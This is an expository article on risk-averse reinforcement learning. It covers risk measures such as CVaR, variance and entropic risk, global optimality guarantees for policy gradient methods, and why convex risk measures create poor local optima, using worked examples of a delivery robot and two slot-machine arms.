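# Risk-averse reinforcement learning: global optimality guarantees and learning over long horizons

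## Reinforcement learning and the measurement of risk

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, the agent, learns through trial and error how to act to collect reward. The usual form judges a way of acting only by its expected total reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives rare bad outcomes more weight than they have in an average. The case for this is clearest where failures are rare and severe. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an autonomous car that shortens its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision, and a treatment plan that improves average results but occasionally harms a minority of patients.

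*STOPS* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) identifies two obstacles to using risk-averse reinforcement learning in practice. First, existing risk-averse algorithms were not guaranteed to find the best policy overall, although researchers had already proved such guarantees for ordinary reinforcement learning, even with neural networks. Second, most of these algorithms had to learn from long, unbroken runs of experience. Xu and colleagues argue that long runs tend to pass through hazardous states, from which future outcomes are extremely poor, so collecting data to train a safety-minded agent can be dangerous. They proposed an algorithm that learns from short pieces of experience instead.

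### A small decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

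As an example, a delivery robot at a depot can take either the alley or the main road. Setting out earns nothing, and the reward for the outcome comes at the next step. The main road always leads to a slow delivery, worth 10. The alley has a 0.8 probability of a quick delivery, worth 20, a 0.15 probability of a locked gate, worth 0, and a 0.05 probability of a fall down some stairs, worth −40. The robot then stays in a final state where every reward is 0.

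A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. "Always take the alley" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the depot. A transition is one step of experience: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Consecutive transitions in an unbroken sequence form a trajectory, or run. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

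where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, far lower than is usual in practice but kind to the arithmetic, the alley produces a return of 10, 0 or −20, and the main road a certain return of 5. The alley's expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × (−20) = 7, so an agent that maximises the average takes the alley. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here and 100 at γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément notes that the effort most algorithms need grows with this number, so farsighted problems are hard ones even before risk enters.

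Later sections also rely on the occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, with step t carrying the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The alley policy spends half the time at the depot, a quarter on the step after it and a quarter in the final state. The quarter on the step after the depot splits into 0.2 for the quick delivery, 0.0375 for the gate and 0.0125 for the stairs. Averaging the rewards with these weights gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.0125 × (−40) = 3.5. For every policy, this average equals the expected return times 1 − γ, so one can recover the expected return from single transitions drawn in proportion to the occupancy measure, without knowing which run each came from.

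### Five ways to put a number on risk

A risk measure turns a random outcome into a single number. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) points out that finance texts work with both losses and rewards. The level α of a tail measure also varies in meaning, sometimes giving the size of the tail and sometimes its complement. From here on, outcomes are rewards, so higher is better, and α is the fraction of worst outcomes that a tail measure includes, so a small α means strong risk aversion. Results proved for costs, or with α as the complement, are converted to these conventions.

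In the table below, G is the return and R is the reward at a single step, drawn according to the occupancy measure. (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Quantity | Formula | Alley | Main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | E[G] | 7 | 5 |
| Variance of the return | E[G²] − (E[G])² | 51 | 0 |
| Reward volatility | E[R²] − (E[R])² | 87.75 | 18.75 |
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.1 | smallest x with P(G ≤ x) ≥ α | 0 | 5 |
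| CVaR, α = 0.1 | max over η of η − (1/α) E[(η − G)₊] | −10 | 5 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)] | 2.06 | 5 |

**Variance** is the oldest measure of risk. The alley's return has a variance of 51, of which the fall contributes 36.45, although it happens only once in twenty runs. An agent usually maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the aversion. At λ = 0.1 the alley scores 1.9 and the road 5, so the agent now prefers the road. A drawback is that variance is symmetric, so an unexpectedly good outcome raises it as much as an equally unexpected bad one.

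**Reward volatility** is the variance of the reward at a single step. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues introduced it in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019), motivated by trading, where a bank has to monitor the risk of its positions daily. For the alley, E[R²] = 0.2 × 400 + 0.0125 × 1600 = 100, and subtracting 3.5² leaves 87.75.

This volatility differs from the variance of the return. The main road involves no randomness, yet its volatility is 18.75 because the robot receives 10 at one step and 0 at the others. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) makes the general objection that adding a constant to the reward at one step of a deterministic run leaves the variance of the return at zero but can change the per-step variance a lot. If the slow delivery earned a reward of 20 instead of 10, the road's volatility would quadruple to 75, although the route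 would be no riskier.

Bisi and colleagues proved an inequality that connects the two quantities, Var(G) ≤ Var(R)/(1 − γ)². Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, infer from it that reducing volatility implicitly reduces the variance of the return. That inference seems a bit too strong, because lowering an upper bound on the variance need not lower the variance itself. The bound can also be very loose. For the alley it is 351, while the true variance is 51, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is 10,000 times Var(R).

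**Value-at-risk** (VaR) is a quantile of the return. The worst 5% of alley runs end on the stairs and the next 15% end at the gate with a return of 0, so VaR at the 10% level is 0. It would still be 0 if the penalty for falling were ten times as large, which is a serious defect in a measure of catastrophic risk.

**CVaR**, the conditional value-at-risk, fixes this by averaging over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Half of the alley's worst tenth of runs are falls at −20 and half are locked gates at 0, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −10. At α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Some texts, including Muni and colleagues' introduction of the term, define it as the average of all outcomes at or below the value-at-risk. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ for discrete ones such as the alley's, where the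 second would average over all falls and locked gates, together a fifth of all runs, and give −5.

The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, from 2000, gives the right value in both cases:

CVaR(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − X)₊] }.

Here η is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the outcome falls short of it. For the alley, a threshold of −20 has no shortfall and gives −20. A threshold of 0 has an average shortfall of 0.05 × 20 = 1, and subtracting ten times that from 0 gives −10. A threshold of 10 has an average shortfall of 0.05 × 30 + 0.15 × 10 = 3 and gives 10 − 30 = −20. The maximum is at 0, the value-at-risk, because raising η by one unit adds 1 and subtracts 1/α times the probability of ending below η, so the total rises until that probability reaches α. This form is useful for algorithms because only an ordinary expected value remains once η is fixed.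 η is an auxiliary variable, an extra number that turns a risk-averse problem into an ordinary one with changed rewards.

**The entropic risk measure** passes returns through an exponential, so low returns dominate as β grows. For small β, it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The alley's value is about 6.7 at β = 0.01, still higher than the road's, but drops to 2.06 at β = 0.1, which is lower than the road's.

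### Coherence

A common test for choosing among measures is coherence, a set of four properties that Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, list them for costs. For rewards, with ρ the risk measure, they become:

- *Monotonicity.* If X never exceeds Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- *Concavity.* For t between 0 and 1, ρ(tX + (1 − t)Y) ≥ tρ(X) + (1 − t)ρ(Y). Diversifying never hurts.
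- *Translation.* A sure extra amount c adds exactly c: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
- *Positive homogeneity.* For t > 0, ρ(tX) = tρ(X), so a change of currency changes nothing else.

CVaR satisfies all four, but value-at-risk fails concavity. Suppose two robots take the alley independently, with α = 0.06. Each robot alone has a value-at-risk of 0. The chance that at least one falls is 9.75%, which exceeds α, so the value-at-risk of their combined return is −10. Pooling the returns therefore appears to create a risk that neither robot had alone.

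The entropic measure fails positive homogeneity, as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) also notes. Doubling every reward moves the alley's score from 2.06 to −10.95, where homogeneity would require 4.12. This failure is defensible, since many people mind a doubled stake more than twice as much. The mean-minus-variance score violates monotonicity, which is worse and hard to defend. With λ = 1, the alley scores 7 − 51 = −44, below a guaranteed return of −20, even though no alley run ends below −20.

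Equivalently, a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst expected value over some set of reweighted probabilities. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. With α = 0.1, the worst case raises the probability of the fall from 0.05 to 0.5 and leaves 0.5 for the gate, so the expected value is −10, as before.

### Three places to apply a risk measure

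The same risk measure can produce quite different agents depending on where it is applied. Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run, as in the table above. Nested risk applies it again at every step to the remaining return. Per-step risk concerns the reward at a single step, and reward volatility is the main case. Muni and colleagues favour static risk because it directly describes the tail of the total return. Nested risk has a more convenient recursive structure, but in their account its policies are harder to interpret and often overly conservative. For the robot, static and nested CVaR are both −10 because chance enters only once; with chance at several steps, they generally differ. Papers use the term "dynamic" inconsistently. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses "dynamic risk" for nested risk, whereas Huang and colleagues use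 "dynamic coherent risk" for a measure of the return over entire trajectories, which is called static risk here. A simpler method transforms each reward with a curve as it arrives, for example by doubling losses. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (2026) regards this as a subjective weighting of outcomes more than a measure of risk, since it does not rank probability distributions.

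### Chance and an unknown model

All of these calculations took the alley's probabilities as given. Even a robot that knew them perfectly might fall, and more experience would not remove that chance. A separate risk is that the probabilities may be wrong. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition probabilities as random, compute the expected return under each possible set of probabilities, and apply the risk measure to the distribution of those expected returns. When the measure is the worst case, this becomes the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent prepares for the least favourable model. The mathematics overlaps, since a coherent risk measure is itself a worst case over altered probabilities, but caution about chance and caution about the model can lead to opposite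 actions.

Suppose the chance of a fall is either 0.01 or 0.09, and the gate's probability is still 0.15. The alley's expected return is then 8.2 or 5.8, both more than the road's 5, so an agent that guards only against a wrong model takes the alley. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the road under either model, because even with a fall probability of 0.01, the worst tenth of alley runs averages −2.

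## What a global optimality guarantee promises

The first obstacle that Xu and colleagues named, the lack of a guarantee of finding the best policy, concerns policy gradient methods. These methods describe a policy by adjustable parameters θ and repeatedly move them a small step in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. That direction is the gradient, the list of slopes of the expected return with respect to each parameter. A common choice is the softmax policy, which gives every action in every state a score and picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The scores can themselves be the parameters in a finite problem, but in a large one a neural network computes the scores and θ is the network's weights.

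Three quantities recur below. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy π. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. The policy gradient theorem gives the slopes as an average:

∇V = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

with s and a drawn from the occupancy measure of π. An agent can estimate this average from its own experience, without a model of its surroundings.

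A delivery robot that takes the alley with probability p has an expected return of 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p. For a softmax policy, the gradient of this return with respect to the alley's score is 2p(1 − p). The gradient is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.01, where the expected return is 5.02 and could be as high as 7. A tiny gradient is therefore not evidence that a policy is good.

### Why a zero gradient is a weak promise

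With small enough steps and a smooth objective, gradient ascent approaches a stationary point, where the objective doesn't slope upward in any permitted direction. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call this the folklore guarantee. A stationary point may be the global optimum, but it may also be a local optimum or lie in a flat region far from any optimum.

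*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, one leading to each state. Staying left earns −1 per step, staying right earns 0, and crossing in either direction earns −2. If γ = 0.9 and runs are equally likely to start in either state, the best policy is to always go right, which has an expected return of −1. Always going left has an expected return of −10.5.

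Now suppose the agent must go right with the same probability θ in both states. The expected return is −10.5 at θ = 0, falls to about −13.3 near θ = 0.32, then rises to −1 at θ = 1. A learner that starts below 0.32 moves to "always left" and stays there, even though its policy class contains the best policy.

The trap disappears if the agent can choose a separate probability in each state. The expected return is still not concave, because the old policies form the diagonal of the new square of policies, and the dip along that diagonal remains. But the agent can now improve on "always left" by raising the probability of going right when it is already in the right state.

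### Linear in the occupancy measure

The reason is that the expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. As the previous section showed, it equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward under that measure. The occupancy measures of all policies also form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Every local optimum of a linear function on a convex set is global. Most risk measures are not linear in the occupancy measure, so this argument can fail for them.

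Mixing occupancy measures is different from mixing action probabilities. "Always left" spends 0.95 of its discounted time in the left state and 0.05 in the right one, and "always right" does the reverse. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures has a return of −5.75, halfway between the two policies' returns of −10.5 and −1. The policy with this mixed occupancy measure goes right with probability 0.05 in the left state and 0.95 in the right state, so it mostly stays in its current state. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that goes left or right with equal probability in both states. Its return is −12.5, which is worse than that of either original policy.

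### The performance difference lemma

To turn this picture into a guarantee, one needs a link between the gradient and the distance from the optimum. It starts from a lemma that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. For any two policies π and π′,

V_π − V_π′ = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_π′(s, a) ],

where s and a come from the occupancy measure of π, and the advantages are those of π′.

The proof uses the quantity r_t + γV_π′(s_{t+1}) − V_π′(s_t) at each step t of a trajectory generated by π. This quantity compares what happened with what π′ would have earned on average from s_t. Its expected value, given the state and action, is the advantage A_π′(s_t, a_t). In the discounted sum over all steps, every V_π′ term cancels except the one for the starting state, which leaves the return of π minus the value of π′ at that state.

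For the two-state problem, with "always left" as π′, the ingredients are:

| | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "always left" | −10 | −11 |
| Advantage of going right | −1.9 | 1.1 |
| Share of time under "always left" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Share of time under "always right" | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The lemma gives 10 × (0.05 × (−1.9) + 0.95 × 1.1) = 9.5, which matches the gap between −1 and −10.5. The table also shows why "always left" is a trap when both states share one probability. The slope there is 10 × (0.95 × (−1.9) + 0.05 × 1.1) = −17.5, because the loss in the often-visited left state outweighs the gain in the right one.

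### From the lemma to gradient domination

Agarwal and colleagues derive gradient domination in three steps. Here d*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s, and d(s) is the share the current policy spends there.

1. By the lemma, the gap to the optimum is a sum of the current policy's advantages, weighted by d*. Replacing the best policy's action in each state by the one with the largest advantage can only raise the sum. In the example, the largest advantages are 0 in the left state and 1.1 in the right one, and the bound is 10 × 0.95 × 1.1 = 10.45, slightly above the true gap of 9.5.
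2. The learner collects experience with weights d, so the proof replaces d*(s) by d(s) times the largest ratio d*/d over all states. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the bound becomes 19 × 10 × 0.05 × 1.1, again 10.45.
3. The slope of the expected return with respect to the probability of action a in state s is d(s)Q(s, a)/(1 − γ). What remains after the factor 19, namely 10 × 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.55, is therefore the largest gain that the gradient predicts for any change of policy.

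The result is

gap to the optimum ≤ max over s of d*(s)/d(s) × largest gain predicted by the gradient.

If the ratio is finite and the gain predicted from the gradient is zero, the gap is zero. The inequality also covers approximate stationary points. For example, with a ratio of 19, a predicted gain of 0.01 leaves a gap of at most 0.19. This bound allows rates of convergence, whereas the absence of bad stationary points alone would give only convergence in the limit.

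### Coverage of the states that matter

The ratio d*/d measures how well the learner's experience covers the states that the best policy visits. Because a policy spends at least a share 1 − γ of its discounted time on the starting distribution μ, the ratio is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest value of d*/μ, which Agarwal and colleagues call the distribution mismatch coefficient. This coefficient is one of the concentrability coefficients, and it concerns only the best policy. Older versions bound the mismatch for every possible policy, which restricts the dynamics of the problem.

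Suppose every run of the two-state problem starts in the left state. "Always left" then never visits the right state, so the slope for going right there is zero, and the slope for crossing from the left state is negative. The policy is therefore a stationary point with a return of −10, although crossing once and staying would earn −2. The ratio is infinite, so the inequality gives no bound. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that leaving states out of the starting distribution can create a suboptimal stationary point that attracts gradient ascent from nearby.

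Even when all the probabilities are positive, the gradient can be too small to be useful in practice. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. If the policy moves forward with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000 and the discount factor they use, the gradient is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the return is at least 125 short of the optimum. This holds for exact gradients, so more data would not help.

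The usual remedy is to start training runs in many different states. This is easy in a simulator, but with a physical robot it could mean starting some runs at the top of the stairs, the kind of danger a risk-averse method is meant to avoid.

### The risk-neutral results

Most of the central results date from 2019 and 2020. For finite problems, Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent directly on the action probabilities finds a policy within ε of the optimum after about

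64γ|S||A|D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, D is the mismatch coefficient and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the two-state problem, with its rewards rescaled to that range and ε = 0.1, this is about 83 billion steps. The bound is a worst case, and real runs may need far fewer, but it shows how little a global guarantee can say about practical speed. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, or 2,000 here. Its bound contains no mismatch coefficient. This relies on exact advantages in every state, including rarely visited ones, and the dependence on coverage returns in their analysis of approximate methods.

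Softmax policies are harder because each slope contains the action's own probability as a factor and vanishes as that probability shrinks. Agarwal and colleagues proved convergence only in the limit. Mei and colleagues then proved that the gap after t steps is of order 1/t, and that plain softmax gradient ascent cannot close it faster. The constant in this rate depends on the smallest probability the best action receives during learning. In an experiment with one state and three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, they started from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 and came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first came to favor the second-best action, and the algorithm needed more than 7,000 steps to escape. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) reports the result stated in its title, and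 research on faster escape continues, for instance in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026).

Bhandari and Russo asked which restricted classes of policies have no bad stationary points. Their main condition is that the class is closed under policy improvement. This means that for every policy in the class, the class also contains the policy that takes the best action in each state, assuming the old policy is followed afterwards. The shared-probability class doesn't meet this condition, because the improvement on "always left" is to stay put in both states. If a class meets the condition and the one-step improvement problem has no bad stationary points, the full problem has none either. Linear policies for linear-quadratic control, where the state evolves linearly and costs are quadratic, satisfy both conditions.

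*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) studies a variant of PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update moves the policy. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) studies ordinary and natural policy gradients. Both papers prove their results for two-layer networks so wide that training barely moves each weight, and the network stays close to a linear function of its weights. For K iterations, Liu and colleagues need a policy network whose width grows like K⁶, which is 10¹² units for 100 iterations, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues need a width of order T⁸ for the ordinary gradient to approach a stationary point at their stated rate over T iterations. Both papers also assume that such a network can represent the Q function of every policy and that a mismatch between distributions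 is bounded. The networks that people train in practice are much narrower and deeper.

| Result | Policies | Gradients | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, direct ascent | All, finite problem | Exact | Best of T policies, gap of order 1/√T |
| Agarwal and colleagues, natural gradient | Softmax, finite problem | Exact | Last policy, gap of order 1/T |
| Mei and colleagues | Softmax, finite problem | Exact | Last policy, gap of order 1/t |
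| Bhandari and Russo | Classes closed under improvement | Exact | Every stationary point is optimal |
| Wang and colleagues, natural gradient | Wide two-layer networks | Sampled | Gap of order 1/√T |
| Liu and colleagues | Wide two-layer networks | Sampled | Best of K policies, gap of order 1/√K |

Recent work mostly extends gradient domination to other structured problems. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves it for linear-quadratic control averaged over several systems, provided the systems are similar. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) assumes the property and deduces that the gap shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. This rate is faster, but the guarantee depends on the assumption. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*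 (2025) uses gradient-domination inequalities to prove convergence for constrained problems. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and exact gradient ascent converges because the objective has forms of local concavity, even though the expected reward is not concave.

### Five questions to ask of any guarantee

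1. **Which objective?** A method may optimise a convenient substitute. Mei and colleagues obtain much faster convergence by adding a bonus for randomness, but the optimum moves. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the optimal policy in their three-action example picks the best action only 73% of the time.
2. **Which class of policies?** "Globally optimal" means the best in the class considered. A restricted class may exclude good policies, and it may create traps even when it includes the best one, as the shared probability did.
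3. **Exact or sampled gradients?** Exact gradients require full knowledge of the problem. With samples, one must also ask how the learner draws them. Wang and colleagues sample from the occupancy measure by restarting the process with probability 1 − γ at every step, which presumes that restarts are possible.
4. **Which assumptions?** The ones to look for are a bounded mismatch, extreme network width, the ability to represent every Q function, and gradient domination itself, which some papers prove and others assume.
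5. **Does the last, the average or the best policy converge?** A guarantee for the best of T policies leaves the user to find out which one it was, by evaluating them all. A bound on the average gap covers a policy picked at random from the T. It does not cover a policy with averaged action probabilities, which in the two-state problem can be worse than each of the policies averaged.

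## Why risk measures create local optima

The expected return has no bad local optima when every policy is available and training covers the important states, because it is linear in the occupancy measure. CVaR and mean minus variance are instead convex, so a random mixture of two policies scores at most the average of their scores, and often less. An agent that learns by small steps has to pass through such mixtures to get from one action to another, so it can settle on a poor policy because every nearby policy is worse.

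### A valley between two arms

A single decision is enough to create a local optimum. In this made-up example, an agent chooses once between two slot-machine arms. Arm A always pays 1. Arm B pays 3 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average of the worse half of outcomes.

Arm A scores 1. The worse half of arm B's outcomes consists of zeros with probability 0.1 and threes with probability 0.4, so B scores (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 3)/0.5 = 2.4. Arm B also has the higher mean, 2.7, so this agent and a risk-neutral one should both choose it.

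If the policy picks B with probability p, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.1p, 1 with probability 1 − p and 3 with probability 0.9p. Up to p = 5/9, the worse half of outcomes contains only zeros and ones, and CVaR is 1 − 0.2p. Above 5/9, the worse half also includes some threes, and CVaR is 3.4p − 1.

| Probability of B | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
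| 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.556 | 1.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 2.28 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Gradient ascent from p = 0.5 moves towards A and ends there, with a score of 1. At p = 0.5, choosing B slightly more often adds zeros to the worse half of outcomes, which lowers CVaR. It also adds threes, but these all fall in the better half, which CVaR leaves out, so they don't affect the gradient.

### The argument, premise by premise

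**A random policy mixes probability distributions.** If a policy chooses arm B with probability p and arm A otherwise, its outcomes have distribution (1 − p)μ + pν, where μ and ν are the outcome distributions of A and B. The same holds for whole runs if the agent tosses a coin once at the start and then follows one of two policies throughout. If it randomises at every step, the distribution of the return depends on the action probabilities in a more complicated way, but it is still linear in the probabilities at any one state that a run visits at most once, as long as the rest of the policy stays fixed. For measures of per-step risk, the distributions being mixed are occupancy measures. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write the CVaR of a single-step reward as an ordinary average under the occupancy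 measure, maximised over a threshold.

**CVaR is a maximum of functions that are linear in the distribution.** In the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, each threshold η gives the score

f_η(μ) = η − (1/α) E[(η − X)₊],

where X has distribution μ. For a fixed η this is an expected value, so it is linear in μ. In the example, η = 1 gives the line 1 − 0.2p and η = 3 gives the line 3.4p − 1. CVaR is whichever line is higher. In general,

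CVaR((1 − p)μ + pν) = max over η of { (1 − p) f_η(μ) + p f_η(ν) } ≤ (1 − p) CVaR(μ) + p CVaR(ν),

which is the definition of convexity. The inequality arises because a single threshold has to serve both distributions on the left, while each can have its own on the right. Arm A's best threshold is 1 and arm B's is 3.

*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) describes a way to undo this loss. Suppose a fair coin gives arm A to one of two people and arm B to the other. Each faces a CVaR of 0.9, although the arms' separate scores average 1.7. If whoever receives B pays 1 to whoever receives A, both thresholds move to 2. Each person then gets −1 with probability 0.05 and 2 otherwise, so the CVaR is (0.05 × (−1) + 0.45 × 2)/0.5 = 1.7. Blier-Wong and colleagues proved that being able to undo the loss this way, together with two standard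 axioms, characterises a family that contains CVaR, mean minus variance, the entropic measure and the plain mean. Every member is convex under mixing when outcomes are rewards. A learning agent has nobody to trade with, so it bears the whole loss from randomising.

**Maximising a convex function can lead to a poor local optimum.** A convex function on a line segment reaches its maximum at one of the ends, but the other end can be a local optimum, with lower values between them. In a larger problem, the corners of the set of policies take the place of the ends. The agent acts deterministically at these corners, and many of them can be local optima.

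*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) attributes the difficulty of proving optimality to the nonlinearity of risk measures. The direction of the curvature also matters. For example, some exploration methods maximise the entropy of an agent's state visits, which is nonlinear in the occupancy measure but concave, so any local maximum is also global. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues analysed policy gradients for general functions of the occupancy measure in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Under their assumptions, they obtained global optimality bounds for concave objectives, but for nonconcave ones they could only bound the distance from a stationary point.

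### Why portfolios behave differently

CVaR is known for being easy to optimise, and this holds in portfolio choice, where an investor mixes the payoffs of A and B. If a fraction w of the money goes into B and the rest into A, the portfolio pays 1 − w with probability 0.1 and 1 + 2w with probability 0.9. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is therefore 0.2(1 − w) + 0.8(1 + 2w) = 1 + 1.4w, which rises linearly from 1 to 2.4 as w goes from 0 to 1, so gradient ascent reaches B from any starting point. Splitting the money evenly gives a CVaR of 1.7, whereas choosing one arm at random with equal probability gives 0.9, although both have a mean of 1.85.

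Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, explain that combining outcomes diversifies, since one investment can make up for another's losses, whereas combining distributions means choosing between them at random, which adds a source of risk. The coherence axiom of concavity concerns outcomes, so it does not guarantee concavity over the distributions that a policy mixes when it randomises.

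Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution and satisfy monotonicity, translation and the diversification axiom, only the mean is concave in both senses. Acciaio and Svindland proved this under a mild continuity condition. The core of their proof starts from the fact that any distribution over finitely many outcomes is a mixture of sure outcomes. A measure that is concave under mixing must give the distribution at least the average of those outcomes, which is the mean. A risk-averse measure gives it at most the mean, so a measure with both properties must equal the mean. Acciaio and Svindland also constructed coherent measures that are not convex under mixing, but CVaR is convex in this sense.

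*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) trained agents under a limit on CVaR. Its policy gradient method learned a policy with an average reward of −1.997 and a CVaR of −2.000, after converting costs to rewards. An actor-critic method, which also learns value estimates, reached −1.326 and −2.145. The first policy was thus slightly safer in the tail but much worse on average, leaving part of the risk limit unused. The paper attributes such slack to "a problem of local optimality" and reports that earlier experiments had produced it too. The experiment did not isolate this cause, but the explanation fits the argument that risk measures create local optima.

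The paper then points out that mixing the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one could use up the slack. This works because CVaR changes continuously with the mixing probability, so some mixture meets the limit exactly, and its mean lies between those of the two policies. The paper instead justifies the mixture by the convexity of CVaR, but that convexity applies to combining outcomes, whereas mixing policies mixes their distributions.

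### The same valley under mean minus variance

The variance of a mixture is the sum of the average variance within the arms and the variance caused by choosing between them at random. In the two-arm example these terms are 0.81p and 2.89p(1 − p), where 2.89 is the square of the difference between the arms' means. The second term is zero when the agent always picks the same arm and largest at p = 0.5.

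The score is therefore

1 + 1.7p − λ(3.7p − 2.89p²).

The p² term is positive, so the score is convex. At λ = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 1.89, but the score drops to 0.65 at p = 0.35 before it rises. A learner that starts at p = 0.3 ends at A. For every λ between about 0.46 and 2.10, A is a local optimum even though B is the better arm. Below that range the score rises all the way from A to B, and above it A is the better arm.

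The same algebra applies beyond this example. Variance is E[X²] − (E[X])², so subtracting λ times the variance adds −λE[X²], which is linear in the distribution, and λ(E[X])², which is convex because it is the square of a linear function. Reward volatility has the same form, with the occupancy measure as the distribution.

### The entropic exception

The entropic measure, −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)], does not create suboptimal local optima. It is a decreasing function of E[exp(−βX)], which is linear in the distribution of X. Maximising the measure therefore means minimising a linear function, whose local minima are all global.

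With β = 1, the expected value is 0.368 for arm A and 0.145 for arm B, and it falls linearly as p increases. The score is 1 for A, 1.36 for an even mixture and 1.93 for B, so gradient ascent reaches B from any interior starting point. With β = 3, B scores only 0.77, and the agent moves to A from every starting point, which is the right choice for an agent this risk-averse.

The even mixture's score of 1.36 is below the average of the two arms' scores, 1.47, so the entropic measure is also convex under mixing. Convexity allows valleys but does not guarantee them. The entropic measure has no valleys because it has convex level sets, meaning that if two distributions have the same score, every mixture of them has that score too. A valley would violate this because it has two points with equal scores and lower scores between them. CVaR lacks this property. In the two-arm example, its score is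 1 at both p = 0 and p = 0.588, but 0.89 at p = 0.556.

Blier-Wong and colleagues note that, among the members of their family that respect monotonicity, only the entropic measure has convex level sets, and it approaches the plain mean as β shrinks. Expectiles, which lie outside that family, also have convex level sets. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) identifies them as essentially the only coherent measures that do. An expectile is the value at which the average excess above it equals a fixed multiple of the average shortfall below it. With a multiple of 3, arm A scores 1, an even mixture 1.36 and arm B 2.25, again with no valley between the arms.

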